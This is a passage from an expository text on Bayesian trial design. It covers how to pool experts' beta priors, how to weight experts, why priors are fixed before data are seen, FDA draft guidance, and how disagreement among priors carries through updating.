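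The problem also appears in the panel. The members put the next patient's chance of responding at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, or odds of ¼, 1 and 4. The geometric mean of these odds is 1, so pooling the three probabilities logarithmically gives 0.50. The mean of a prior for θ is also the probability that the next patient responds, but pooling the members' priors logarithmically gives a prior with mean 0.575. The linear pool gives 0.50 whether it combines the probabilities or the priors.

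*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that no formula has both properties unless it adopts one member's prior and ignores the rest. A group must therefore decide which property to give up. Dietrich and List (2014) observe that philosophers face the same choice, since juries and climate panels have to combine opinions as statisticians combine priors.

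Some people want the group to learn as one rational person would. They reject plain averaging because its result depends on whether the members pool before or after the evidence arrives. Defenders of this averaging, called the linear pool, argue that it is fair because each member has a fixed weight on every question and the group keeps any probability on which all its members agree. But fairness between the members is no reason to think that the pool matches the evidence. If two doctors each reach 80% from independent test results, they should together be surer than 80%, yet any kind of average of their probabilities is still 80%.

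Lindley, and separately Genest and Zidek, rejected the test itself. They argued that a pooled distribution is not any individual's belief, so we have no reason to expect it to behave like one. This is a fair reply if the pool only summarises a range of opinion. It is much weaker if a panel plans to update the pool on data, because the panel then treats the pool as its own belief.

A group that will pool its priors once, before seeing the data, and then use Bayes' theorem does not need external Bayesianity, since it will never pool posteriors. It can use the linear pool to keep the disagreement visible. If the members may each analyse the data and report back, the logarithmic pool is safer, provided no member is badly overconfident.

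### Weights from past performance

Equal weights seem unfair if some members are better judges than others. In the 1980s Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed the classical method, which sets the weights by a test. The experts answer seed questions, to which the organisers know the answers and the experts do not. An expert's weight in a linear pool is then proportional to

calibration × informativeness

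and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight at all.

Calibration measures whether the true answers fall where the expert's probabilities imply. If the expert gives a median and two quartiles, these divide the possible answers into four ranges, and about a quarter of the true answers should fall in each. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Suppose two experts each answer twenty questions. The first expert's ranges contain 6, 4, 4 and 6 of the true answers, which gives a score of 0.85. The second expert is overconfident, with counts of 8, 2, 2 and 8 and a score of 0.05. The second expert's informativeness score, which is higher for narrower intervals, would have to be sixteen times the first's for their overall scores to be equal.

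Weights based on seed questions can change a lot because of a few answers, and the questions are hard to write and take up the experts' time. Williams and colleagues cite Clemen's estimate that the method probably needs more than ten questions to perform well. They also cite Bolger and Rowe, who calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibrations would take 1,546 judgements.

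Williams and colleagues used ten seed questions to compare the classical method, equal weights and the Sheffield method of discussion. Their three experts were consultants helping to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease, and two of them had helped to write the grant application. Each expert answered the questions alone, and the group answered them again after discussion. To avoid testing the classical method on the questions that had set its weights, the researchers scored it on each question using weights from the other nine.

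They used three scores. The Brier score here is the squared distance between the median and the true answer. The logarithmic score depends on the curve's height at the true answer, and the quadratic score combines that height with a penalty for concentrated curves.

| | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (lower is better) | Quadratic (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |
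| Classical method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Expert 3 | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Expert 2 | 26.9 | 45.9 | 0.19 |
| Expert 1 | 2939.8 | 48.5 | 0.18 |

Discussion did best on two scores and the classical method on the third. The equal-weight pool almost matched the classical method except on the Brier score, where Expert 3 alone did slightly better than the pool. But nobody knew in advance that Expert 3 would be the best, and a trial team relying on Expert 1 would have done much worse.

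With three experts and ten questions, these rankings are fragile. The classical method gave Expert 1 no weight and the other two 0.52 and 0.48. Expert 1's answers had differed sharply from the others' on the four questions that asked for a number of people in 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those four questions, Expert 1 would have had the most weight, at 0.45, and the other two 0.26 and 0.29. The original weights may have reflected how comfortable each expert was with an unfamiliar scale. The comparison also favoured discussion, because by then the experts were answering the questions for the second time and had a facilitator to explain them.

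In larger comparisons, performance weights helped a little or not at all. Williams and colleagues report that in the 48 data sets Ganguly and co-authors (2014) examined, the error was 3% higher under equal weights than under the classical method, which was also better calibrated most of the time. Clemen (2008) found that the classical method gave more informative but less well calibrated distributions than equal weights. Lin and Cheng (2009) found that the two methods performed about equally well and that both did better than the best single expert. In Hammitt and Zhang's (2013) study of synthetic data, however, the best expert did better than both.

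For a three-member panel, a gain of this size would hardly justify writing and answering a dozen or more test questions. The effort is easier to justify when the same experts will judge many quantities, because they only need to answer one set of test questions.

### Treating the members' priors as data

Wilson and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that the classical method assumes the experts judge independently, but experts who have all read the same dossier do not. Performance weighting also often gives all the weight to a few experts, and sometimes to only one.

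Bayesian reconciliation is an alternative to pooling. It starts with the prior of a decision maker, such as a funder or a regulator, who treats the experts' answers as observations and updates on them by Bayes' theorem. The resulting posterior then serves as the prior for the trial. Unlike a pooled prior, it represents what one particular person believes after hearing the experts.

The hard part is specifying the likelihood, which is the probability of the experts' answers if the true rate were θ. Suppose a funder has almost no opinion of its own, and the panel's three best guesses have log-odds of −1.39, 0 and 1.39. The funder thinks each member's error on this scale is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1.4. If the errors are independent, the average log-odds has a standard deviation of 1.4/√3 = 0.81, and the funder's 95% interval for the response rate runs from 0.17 to 0.83. If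 each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.14 and the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.90. If past trials had shown that the optimist usually guesses too high, the funder could also lower that member's answer before combining it with the others.

Few decision makers could state such correlations confidently. Later versions estimate them with a hierarchical model, which places experts in groups and assumes that answers vary less within a group than between groups. *Combining expert opinions in prior elicitation* (Albert, Donnet and colleagues, 2010) groups experts by background or school of thought, and adds a layer for the error each expert makes in expressing knowledge as numbers. Wilson and colleagues suggest grouping experts by the reasons they give, so that five people with the same argument do not count for more than two people with different ones. In their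 model, the decision maker's uncertainty does not shrink to zero as the number of experts grows. *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) extends an earlier model, which assumed independent forecasters, to forecasters whose estimates are correlated.

Wilson and colleagues tested their model on a study in which eleven experts had answered eleven seed questions about erosion in dams. The best expert had an average logarithmic score of −2.78, the equal-weight pool −1.70 and the reconciled distribution −0.68, where higher is better. At the true answer, the reconciled curve was therefore typically about 2.8 times as high as the pool's. Every expert had been overconfident, and the model produced much wider intervals.

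They then applied it to all 45 studies in a database at Delft University of Technology, without grouping the experts. By the same score, it did better than individual experts, equal weights and the classical method. This is stronger evidence than results from one small group, though a different score might rank the methods differently, as it did for Williams and colleagues. Reconciliation needs simulation software and a statistician to choose the model. With only three members, the decision maker's own prior can strongly influence the result.

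### The BIPED trial

Trial teams often settle for the simplest formula. BIPED is an international trial of epinephrine and dexamethasone, given together to infants who come to an emergency department with bronchiolitis, an infection of the airways. It tests whether the drugs reduce the proportion of infants admitted to hospital within seven days. Lan, Plint and colleagues (2022), in *Remote, real-time expert elicitation to determine the prior probability distribution*, describe how fifteen clinicians from Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand set the prior in three 90-minute online workshops.

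Each clinician read about the same infant and estimated how many of 100 similar infants would be admitted to hospital, first with the usual care and then with the two drugs. They gave the lowest and highest plausible numbers before their best estimate, and software fitted a beta distribution to the three answers. They could revise their answers after a discussion. Because the clinicians attended different workshops, they could not all agree on one prior. The team instead combined their thirty curves into two equally weighted linear pools, one for each treatment.

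Most clinicians expected slightly fewer admissions with the drugs, but their curves differed greatly in location and width. The pooled curves had several peaks. Lan and colleagues say that the pooled curves show the differences between the experts, not the belief of one impartial observer. The discussion made the group less certain how much the drugs would help. None of the clinicians criticised the pooled curves when the team sent them out for comment, perhaps because they approved or perhaps only because they were busy.

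The team wanted the 95% interval for the difference in admission rates to average less than nine percentage points wide. This took 410 infants in each arm with the pooled priors and 610 with uniform priors. Some of this reduction may come from where the clinicians placed their curves, so their opinions did not necessarily provide as much information as 200 infants per arm. The calculation averages over the admission rates that are likely under the prior, and the same number of infants gives a more precise estimate of a rate near 0 or 1 than of one near a half.

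The team also treated the two admission rates as independent, but acknowledged that this may be wrong. A clinician who expects many admissions under the usual care will probably expect many with the drugs too. Pooling each treatment's curves separately loses that connection, so the prior for the difference between the treatments can combine one clinician's view of the usual care with another's view of the drugs.

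## Fixing the prior before the data are seen

The panel should settle on its prior, whether by discussion or by formula, before anyone looks at the trial's results. If the data have already shaped the prior, the panel counts them again when it updates. The algebra works the same way in either case, so nobody will notice the mistake from it.

### Counting the same patients twice

Suppose the panel has not chosen a prior when the results come in. Its members see that 12 of 20 patients responded, decide that Beta(12, 8) looks about right, and update it with the same 12 responses and 8 failures. Their posterior is Beta(24, 16), with a standard deviation of 0.077. A uniform prior would have given Beta(13, 9), with a standard deviation of 0.103.

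The first posterior is as narrow as if 40 patients had taken part. It gives a 90% chance that more than half of all patients would respond, compared with 81% from the uniform prior. If the panel counted its twenty patients ten times, it would arrive at Beta(120, 80), and that chance would rise to 99.8%. In a large trial, counting the patients just twice divides the posterior standard deviation by √2, so an interval that should contain the true rate 95% of the time contains it only about 83% of the time.

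The panel can legitimately use data to choose its prior if it doesn't use the same data again when updating. For example, it could base the prior on the first ten patients and then update on only the other ten.

Using the data twice also spoils comparisons between hypotheses. For example, one doctor might claim that every patient will respond, so θ = 1, while another holds a uniform prior. If twenty out of twenty patients then respond, the first doctor will have given that result a probability of 1 and the second 1/21, so the data favour the first by 21 to 1. *Prediction is Easy, Especially About the Past* uses this pair of hypotheses to criticise the posterior Bayes factor, a method that replaces the second doctor's prior with the posterior, here Beta(21, 1), before calculating the probability of the same data. That probability rises to 21/41, and the first doctor's advantage drops to about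 2 to 1. It would stay below 2 to 1 even after a million responses in a row, because the second doctor's prediction already uses the results it is tested on.

### Choosing a prior for its conclusion

A panel can misuse the data by letting them influence which prior it chooses, even if it doesn't copy them into a and b. Suppose the members plan to recommend a larger trial if there is more than an 80% probability that over half of all patients would respond. With 12 responses, the consensus prior gives 78%. A disappointed member then says that the uniform prior, which gives 81%, is more neutral.

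Both priors are reasonable, but the uniform prior came up only because the consensus prior had produced an unwelcome result. If 13 patients had responded, Beta(4, 4) would have given 88% and nobody would have suggested changing the prior.

To see the harm, suppose exactly half of all patients would respond. Under Beta(4, 4), the panel needs at least 13 responses in 20 to recommend the larger trial, which would happen by chance 13% of the time. If the panel may switch to the uniform prior after seeing the data, 12 responses are enough, and it will recommend the trial 25% of the time. If it may also switch to the optimist's Beta(16, 4), 7 responses are enough, and it will recommend the trial 94% of the time.

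In *Posterior-Hacking*, Simonsohn (2014) argues that selective reporting harms Bayesian conclusions as much as it harms significance tests. One of his examples is an experiment in which he and two colleagues deliberately misused statistics to "show" that hearing a song made undergraduates younger.

Choosing a prior after seeing the data is especially tempting when two camps already distrust each other. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. The 2023 paper *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* describes the Transparent Psi Project, which repeated one of these experiments in several laboratories. *A multi-laboratory replication of a precognition experiment*, from the project's funder, the BIAL Foundation, explains that participants saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one hid a picture. Believers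 and sceptics agreed in advance on the protocol, including several beta priors.

The priors belonged in that agreement because, once the result was known, each side could have defended a prior that favoured its own view. Suppose, for example, that participants guess correctly 5,100 times in 10,000. If they are only guessing, the probability of exactly that count is about 0.0011. A sceptic might represent the rival hypothesis by a uniform prior, which gives the count a probability of 0.0001, so the data favour chance by about 11 to 1. A believer would object that nobody expects people to be right 90% of the time, and might propose Beta(1250, 1250), which keeps nearly all of its probability between 0.48 and 0.52. Under that prior the count has a probability of 0.0024, and the data favour a departure from chance by about 2 to 1.

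Seeing the results may also remind a panel member of relevant evidence that everyone had forgotten. The panel can then add an analysis with a revised prior, but it should still report the analysis with the agreed prior and say when it made the change.

### What the panel should write down

A record that gives only a = 4 and b = 4 leaves plenty of room for choices after the fact. The panel should also fix:

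- The population and the outcome. If 12 patients have responded by eight weeks but only 9 by four weeks, the panel could pick whichever count it likes unless it has already defined a response.
- The pooling rule, if it uses one. With 12 responses in 20, the probability that more than half of all patients would respond is about 81% under the linear pool, 85% under the logarithmic pool and 90% if the panel adds the hyperparameters.
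- The decision threshold. A result of 78% is a failure if the threshold is 80% and a success if it is 75%.
- The alternative priors that it will try, and a promise to report the results from all of them.

The panel should also say how many patients it will treat and when it will look at the data, even though the plan for ending an experiment usually does not affect the posterior. Giordano (2025), in *Of course Bayesian inference is susceptible to p-hacking*, warns that people mistake this property for a general immunity to p-hacking (trying one analysis after another until something looks convincing). The property does not protect against changing the prior or the outcome.

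*Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics* (2026) goes further and concludes that repeated analyses remove most, if not all, of the numerical meaning of a posterior probability. This is too strong for anyone who believes the prior, because under Bayes' theorem the posterior is the same however many times the team has looked at the data. But a reader with a more sceptical prior has reason to worry, because a team that stops at the first favourable moment will sometimes stop during a lucky run, and an optimistic prior will do little to correct for it.

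### Trying the prior on imagined results

With twenty patients there are only 21 possible counts, so the panel can calculate every posterior it might end up with before it treats anyone. Here are five of them under Beta(4, 4):

| Imagined responses in 20 | Posterior | Mean | Chance that more than half would respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Beta(8, 20) | 0.29 | 1% |
| 8 | Beta(12, 16) | 0.43 | 22% |
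| 12 | Beta(16, 12) | 0.57 | 78% |
| 13 | Beta(17, 11) | 0.61 | 88% |
| 16 | Beta(20, 8) | 0.71 | 99% |

The members can now ask whether an impartial observer should draw these conclusions. For example, would 0.71 be a sensible estimate if 16 of 20 patients responded? If it seems too low, the prior may be too strong.

The panel can also look at the prior predictive distribution, which gives the probability, before the trial, of each possible number of responses. Beta(4, 4) gives a 90% chance of 4 to 16 responses, and about a 5% chance each of 3 or fewer and of 17 or more. A panel member who would be astonished by 3 responses should object now.

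None of this uses the data twice, because an invented count contains no information about θ and only helps people find out what they already believe. But the same table shows how many responses are needed to reach the threshold under each prior, and a team that wants a favourable result could use it to pick a prior before the trial starts. A date on the document can't rule this out, so the panel has to justify its prior by the evidence behind it.

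### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA announced its draft guidance on Bayesian trials on 12 January 2026 and invited comments. Penn still called it a draft in September 2026. The guidance's recommendations are not binding, but they show what a regulator is likely to want from a company using a Bayesian analysis to seek approval for a drug.

The FDA wants companies to specify and justify the full prior in the trial protocol. They should decide how to search for earlier evidence before they start searching, and explain why they left out any source. Otherwise a company could collect only the favourable studies and still truthfully say that it had fixed its prior before the trial.

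The agency distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will update on the real data, from a design prior, which represents a view of what the true response rate might be. Statisticians draw response rates from a design prior to simulate how the trial would perform. The trial's Bayesian power is the probability of meeting the success criterion, averaged over a design prior.

The FDA recommends trying pessimistic design priors as well as hopeful ones. With its Beta(4, 4) analysis prior, our panel needs 13 responses to declare success. Its Bayesian power is 91% if the design prior is the optimist's, 28% if it is the consensus prior, and 1% if it is the pessimist's. The panel should also ask how often a success would be correct, meaning that more than half of all patients would respond. If response rates follow the consensus prior, about 95% of successes would be correct. If they follow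 the pessimist's prior, successes would be rare and only about 61% of them would be correct.

The success threshold needs a justification too. One option is to limit how often a drug with no benefit would pass, usually to 2.5%. If a true rate of one half counts as no benefit, such a drug would pass the panel's 80% threshold 13% of the time. A threshold of 95% would require 15 responses and reduce this to about 2%. If the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, the FDA also accepts that people can read the posterior probability directly and decide whether the remaining chance that the drug is ineffective is small enough.

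Companies should also plan sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors. Analysts commonly add a sceptical prior and an enthusiastic one, a practice Penn traces to Spiegelhalter and colleagues in 1994. The FDA considers a sceptical prior natural when several closely related drugs have failed.

A sensitivity analysis can also start from the conclusion and find the prior that would overturn it. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) applies this to a result from RECOVERY, a trial of COVID-19 treatments. To find that result unconvincing, a sceptic would need a prior equivalent to an earlier trial with 389 deaths among 1,038 patients in each arm. The actual result came from 283 deaths in one arm and 95 in the other. The panel's result is far more fragile, falling from 81% under the uniform prior to below 80% under Beta(2,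 2), a prior equivalent to data from only four patients.

The FDA lists consensus opinions among the possible sources for a prior, but mentions formal expert elicitation only as a way to decide how far to discount earlier data. Even then, it tells companies to consult the agency first and to specify the procedure in advance. One way to discount is to multiply the earlier successes and failures by a fixed factor between 0 and 1 before adding them to a and b. The MYPAN specialists, who judged the relevance of the MYCYC data before seeing the results, in effect applied a factor of about 0.17 when they counted 70 patients as 12. It would be much harder to persuade the FDA to accept a prior built entirely from opinions, like our panel's.

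### Estimating a and b from the data

Some statisticians do estimate hyperparameters from data, in a method called empirical Bayes. Suppose ten other clinics have each treated 20 patients. Their observed response rates average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If every clinic had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the true rates must differ. For a beta prior with mean m and strength s, the variance of the observed rates should be

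[m(1 − m)/n] × [1 + (n − 1)/(s + 1)]

Setting this equal to 0.20² with m = 0.50 and n = 20 gives s ≈ 7.6, or about Beta(3.8, 3.8). The panel can use this as the prior for its own clinic without using its data twice, because the estimate did not include its patients.

If the panel's clinic were one of the eleven in the calculation, its patients would count twice, but they would have only a small influence on a and b. If it were the only clinic, the method would fail. The prior that makes 12 responses in 20 patients most probable puts all of its probability at exactly 0.6, so the posterior would too, despite the small sample.

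Even with many clinics, simple empirical Bayes treats the estimates of a and b as if they were known exactly, so its intervals tend to be too narrow. A hierarchical model corrects this by giving a and b their own prior, fixed in advance, and updating all the parameters together. Each patient's result then enters the likelihood once. The FDA describes how analysts of a liraglutide trial used such a model to estimate the diabetes drug's effect in different regions of the world. In a simple model of this kind, each region's estimate is a weighted average of its own result and the overall result.

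This works only if the clinics are exchangeable, meaning that nobody has a reason, before seeing the data, to expect a higher rate at one than at another. If one clinic treats only severely ill patients, its estimated rate should not move towards the average of the rest unless the model allows for severity.

A prior that depends on the current data in other ways can break the updating rule. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) recommends a prior whose width depends on the sample size, and acknowledges this drawback. If a team using such a prior studies 100 people and later adds 300, updating in two steps gives a different answer from analysing all 400 at once. The panel's posterior was Beta(16, 12) whether it used one batch or two, but a prior of this kind would not guarantee that the two results match.

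### Whether an early prior is realistic

A panel can fix its prior years ahead and still choose a bad one. In *Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them*, Oke (2026) argues that an informative prior should rest on published research rather than on "singular expert opinions", and that a prior is not realistic just because experts say it is. He suggests translating the prior into data and examining the source of those data as critically as the trial itself. Beta(4, 4) is equivalent to data from eight patients, so the panel would have to explain where those patients came from. The optimist would have to do the same for twenty patients, sixteen of whom responded.

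The epidemiologist Sander Greenland similarly wrote in *The Need for Syncretism in Applied Statistics* (2010) that a strong prior can amount to claiming data that do not exist. He also criticised the priors in a Bayesian analysis of 22 trials, which had concluded that vitamin E was unlikely to affect mortality at any dose. According to *Vitamin E, Mortality, and the Bayesian Gloss*, Greenland objected that the analysts had placed large amounts of prior probability on there being no effect. Fixing those priors earlier would not have helped, but Greenland argued that basing them on actual external data would have supported a weaker conclusion.

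Defenders of elicitation can reply that sometimes there are no relevant published studies. Nobody had run a trial in children with the disease that MYPAN studied, so a rule that allowed only published evidence would have left the investigators with a vague prior and a trial far too small to make up for it. Where studies do exist, someone still has to judge how relevant they are. Even *Distribird* (2026), a system that builds priors automatically from published papers, weights each source by its relevance. The published record can also mislead, since studies with striking results are more likely to be published.

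Oke also recommends a reference analysis without the informative prior, which is useful but not neutral. Harrell (2024), in *Traditional Frequentist Inference Uses Unrealistic Priors*, points out that conventional analyses of treatment effects correspond to a prior that favours impossibly large effects. The uniform prior for a proportion is less extreme, but it still assigns a 10% probability to a response rate above 90%, which few doctors would accept for a new treatment.

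Oke's criticism applies most clearly to a single expert who names two numbers and gives no reasons. In a Sheffield-style meeting, members start from a dossier of the published evidence and defend their judgements against it, which already meets much of his demand. The meeting falls short when members agree on a stronger prior than the dossier can support. Our panel discounted evidence from a study of severely ill patients and from a clinic that selected its patients. It should record how many patients each source contained and how heavily it discounted each source, so that a reader who disagrees can change the discount and recalculate a and b.

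## How disagreement among priors carries into the posterior

Suppose the three panel members had not agreed on Beta(4, 4), and each had updated their own prior with the 12 responses in 20 patients. The table compares their conclusions with the one from the consensus prior.

| Member | Prior mean | Posterior after 12 of 20 | Posterior mean | Chance that more than half would respond | Posterior mean after 120 of 200 |
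|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.20 | Beta(14, 16) | 0.467 | 36% | 0.581 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | Beta(17, 13) | 0.567 | 77% | 0.595 |
| Optimist | 0.80 | Beta(28, 12) | 0.700 | 99.5% | 0.618 |
| Consensus | 0.50 | Beta(16, 12) | 0.571 | 78% | 0.596 |

The pessimist's and the optimist's estimates were 0.60 apart before the trial. After 20 patients the gap is 0.23, and after 200 patients with the same response rate it would be 0.04. The consensus posterior is almost the same as the undecided member's because the two priors have the same mean and nearly the same strength.

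### A decision can divide members whose estimates are close

At the panel's 80% threshold, only the optimist would recommend a larger trial after 12 responses. The optimist's probability that more than half of all patients would respond barely changed, from 99.8% before the trial to 99.5% after it, while the pessimist's rose from 2% to 36%.

The members can predict this split before they see the data. To pass 80%, the optimist needs at least 7 responses in 20, the undecided member 13 and the pessimist 16. Any result from 7 to 15 therefore leaves the optimist in favour of the larger trial and the pessimist against it.

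Even with more patients, the members may still disagree about whether the response rate exceeds one half. If 120 of 200 patients responded, even the pessimist would be about 99% sure that it does. But if 100 of 200 responded, the three members would put the chance at 34%, 50% and 79%, although their estimates of the rate would again be only 0.04 apart. When the true rate is close to one half, small differences between the members' curves still affect these probabilities at much larger sample sizes.

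*Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the textbook Bayes Rules!, describes three friends who estimate the share of films that pass the Bechdel test, which requires at least two women who talk to each other about something besides a man. One friend holds a Beta(5, 11) prior and another a Beta(14, 1) prior, with means of 0.31 and 0.93. In a real sample of 99 films, 46 passed, which moves the means to 0.44 and 0.53. The chapter concludes that strong data lead people to a common understanding whatever their priors. This fairly describes the estimates, but the first friend now sees an 11% chance that most films pass, while the second sees a 71% chance.

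### How fast a gap in means closes

In a member's posterior mean, the prior mean has weight s/(s + n), where s is the prior's strength. If two members have the same strength, we can subtract one posterior mean from the other, and the observed proportion cancels:

gap after n trials = [s/(s + n)] × gap before

Walter and Coolen (2016) point out in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* that the number of successes does not appear in this formula. The pessimist and the undecided member both have a strength of 10 and start 0.30 apart. After twenty patients they will be 0.10 apart, no matter how many respond.

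The formula also tells a panel how large a trial it needs. To bring a gap of D down to d takes

n = s × (D/d − 1)

patients. For these two members to come within 0.05 of each other, that is 10 × (0.30/0.05 − 1) = 50 patients. If each had been twice as confident, it would have taken 100.

Two priors can give posterior means that are close together long before the posterior curves mostly overlap. As the number of observations n grows, the gap between the means shrinks roughly as 1/n, but the curves also narrow as 1/√n. The gap measured in standard deviations therefore shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

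QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic starts with Beta(1, 8) and an optimist with Beta(8, 1). After 600 tosses their means are close, at about 0.635 and 0.647. The lecture also measures the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two people give to any one claim about the coin. It starts at 0.99 and is still 0.23 after 600 tosses.

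### How data can create disagreement

Two members can start with the same estimate and end with different ones after seeing the same data. Suppose one doctor has a Beta(5, 5) prior and another has a Beta(50, 50) prior, and 18 of 20 patients respond. The first doctor's estimate rises from 0.50 to 23/30, or 0.767. The second doctor's rises only to 68/120, or 0.567.

For two priors with the same mean m and strengths s₁ and s₂, the gap after n trials is

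|y/n − m| × n|s₁ − s₂|/[(s₁ + n)(s₂ + n)]

The gap is zero before the data, when n is zero, and returns towards zero in a very large trial. If the observed proportion stays the same as the trial grows, the gap is largest when n = √(s₁s₂). This is because dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by n makes the bottom n + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂/n, which is smallest at that value.

The two doctors' disagreement peaks at about 32 patients. If the response rate stays at 90%, they will be 0.21 apart then, 0.11 apart after 200 patients and 0.03 apart after 1,000. A trial of about thirty patients is enough to change the less confident doctor's mind but not the other's.

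Before the trial, the two doctors expected the same response rate on average but differed in how sure they were. One would have given a 47% chance that the rate was between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other 96%. A facilitator who collects only best guesses would miss the disagreement and might report a consensus.

Nielsen and Stewart give a more extreme example in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, which we can retell with a drug. One doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that the drug works, and another thinks there is a 90% chance. Before a fair coin is tossed, both must give a 50% chance that the coin and the drug will "match", meaning heads and the drug works, or tails and it doesn't. The coin then lands heads, and their answers become 10% and 90%. Neither doctor has made a mistake or learned anything about the drug. They disagreed about it from the start, but this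 affected their answers about the match only once they knew how the coin had landed.

Our panel members' estimates of the response rate can't move away from each other in opposite directions like this. Each member's mean moves towards the observed proportion, so two means can move further apart only if they move in the same direction at different speeds. The pessimist's and optimist's priors differ in both mean and strength, and the gap between their posterior means after twenty patients is 1/3 − y/120, where y is the number of responses. It would be 0.30 after 4 responses and 0.20 after 16. The gap is larger when there are few responses because that result contradicts the optimist, whose mean moves more slowly because the optimist's prior is stronger.

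### Keeping a set of priors

A group that does not want to choose one prior can keep a whole set, update every prior in it, and report the range of the results. The statistician Peter Walley proposed a set for people who know almost nothing. It contains every beta prior of a fixed strength s, with any mean between 0 and 1. After y successes in n trials, the posterior means run from

y/(n + s) to (y + s)/(n + s)

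The prior in effect adds s failures to the data at the lower end of the range and s successes at the upper end. Before any data, the range is 0 to 1, which excludes no value. After n trials its width is s/(n + s), so it has halved once n equals s.

Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, presents Walley's example of a bag of coloured marbles. Someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and asks how likely a future draw is to be red. Walley's model with s = 2 gives a range of 1/8 to 3/8. A person with a single flat prior must first list the possible outcomes. Someone who lists only "red" and "not red" gets 2/8, and someone who lists ten colours gets 2/16. Walley's range is the same for both lists.

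The range of posterior means still depends on s. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. With 12 responses in 20 patients, s = 1 gives a range of 0.571 to 0.619, and s = 2 gives 0.545 to 0.636. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which concerns several components failing from one cause, concludes that s = 2 lets the data change the estimate too quickly when a kind of failure has not yet occurred. For example, with s = 2, twenty trials without a success would already limit the mean to at most 2/22, or 0.09.

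Walley's range for s = 2 is much narrower than the panel's, which runs from 0.467 to 0.700. His set includes extreme means, but every prior in it is weak and represents someone who knows very little. Our panelists believe they know quite a lot, so a set that covers the panel must include stronger priors.

Walter and Coolen describe sets of priors in which both the mean and the strength vary. If the panel allows every mean from 0.2 to 0.8 and every strength from 10 to 20, the posterior means range from 0.40 to 0.70. The lower end comes from a prior that nobody on the panel holds, with the pessimist's mean and the optimist's strength. When the strength varies, the range also widens if the observed proportion falls outside the allowed means, which is a useful warning. When the strength is fixed, the width is the same whatever the observed proportion.

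The panel could also keep only its three priors and every weighted average of them. Updating such an average, called a linear pool, gives a weighted average of the members' posteriors, so the probability that more than half would respond must lie between 36% and 99.5%. This range includes the 80% threshold, so data from twenty patients cannot settle the decision for everyone. With 120 responses in 200, the whole range is above 99%, and the members can reach the same decision without agreeing on a prior.

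A range doesn't settle what the panel should do when the threshold falls inside it, though, and the panel must still decide. Waiting for more patients is sensible if more will come, but in a disease as rare as the one in the MYPAN trial, they may not.

### When opinions must merge

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when shared data make people's forecasts agree. Suppose Ann and Ben watch the same endless stream of data, and Ann gives some probability to everything Ben considers possible. Then Ben should be certain that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink to zero. If Ben also gives some probability to everything Ann considers possible, Ann should be certain of this too.

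Mathematicians call the condition absolute continuity. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014) show in *Merging and testing opinions* that it is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. Any two beta priors satisfy it in both directions, because each gives some probability to every interval between 0 and 1. Our panel members should therefore expect to agree eventually.

People who are certain of different values will not come to agree as they see more data. In QuantEcon's example, one person is sure that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and another is sure that it does so 75% of the time. No number of tosses will change either opinion.

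The condition can also hold in one direction only. Suppose a doctor is certain that the response rate is below one half and thinks every value below it equally likely. The undecided member also considers those values possible, so the doctor is certain that the undecided member will eventually agree with her. The undecided member sees a 50% chance that the rate is above one half, in which case they will never agree. If 1,200 of 2,000 patients responded, the doctor's estimate would be 0.499 and the undecided member's would be 0.600.

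Nielsen and Stewart prove a more general version of this result. Under a weaker condition than absolute continuity, a person should be certain that the two sets of forecasts will either merge or end up as far apart as possible, but may not be certain which. They also object that absolute continuity assumes a lot of initial agreement. A panel with beta priors easily satisfies absolute continuity, but only because its members have already agreed that a single response rate applies to all patients and that the trials are independent.

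The theorem does not establish how long merging takes. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins whose chances of heads came from the sceptic's Beta(1, 8) prior. The average distance between the sceptic and the optimist was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the optimist had given almost no probability to such low values.

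Ben can be certain that the forecasts will merge, in the sense of giving it a probability of 1, and still be wrong. A beta prior gives zero probability to any exact rate, such as 0.65, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the forecasts will merge for a coin with exactly that rate. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers rates strictly between 0 and 1, where both posteriors approach the same normal curve, but they need not do so when the rate is 0 or 1.

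### No successes at all

Astronomers may soon have to interpret a survey with no detections. Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) ask in *What if we find nothing?* what we could conclude if a survey of rocky planets around other stars found no sign of life, or no sign of habitability. With no detections among N planets, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a, b + N), so a keeps its prior value however large N is.

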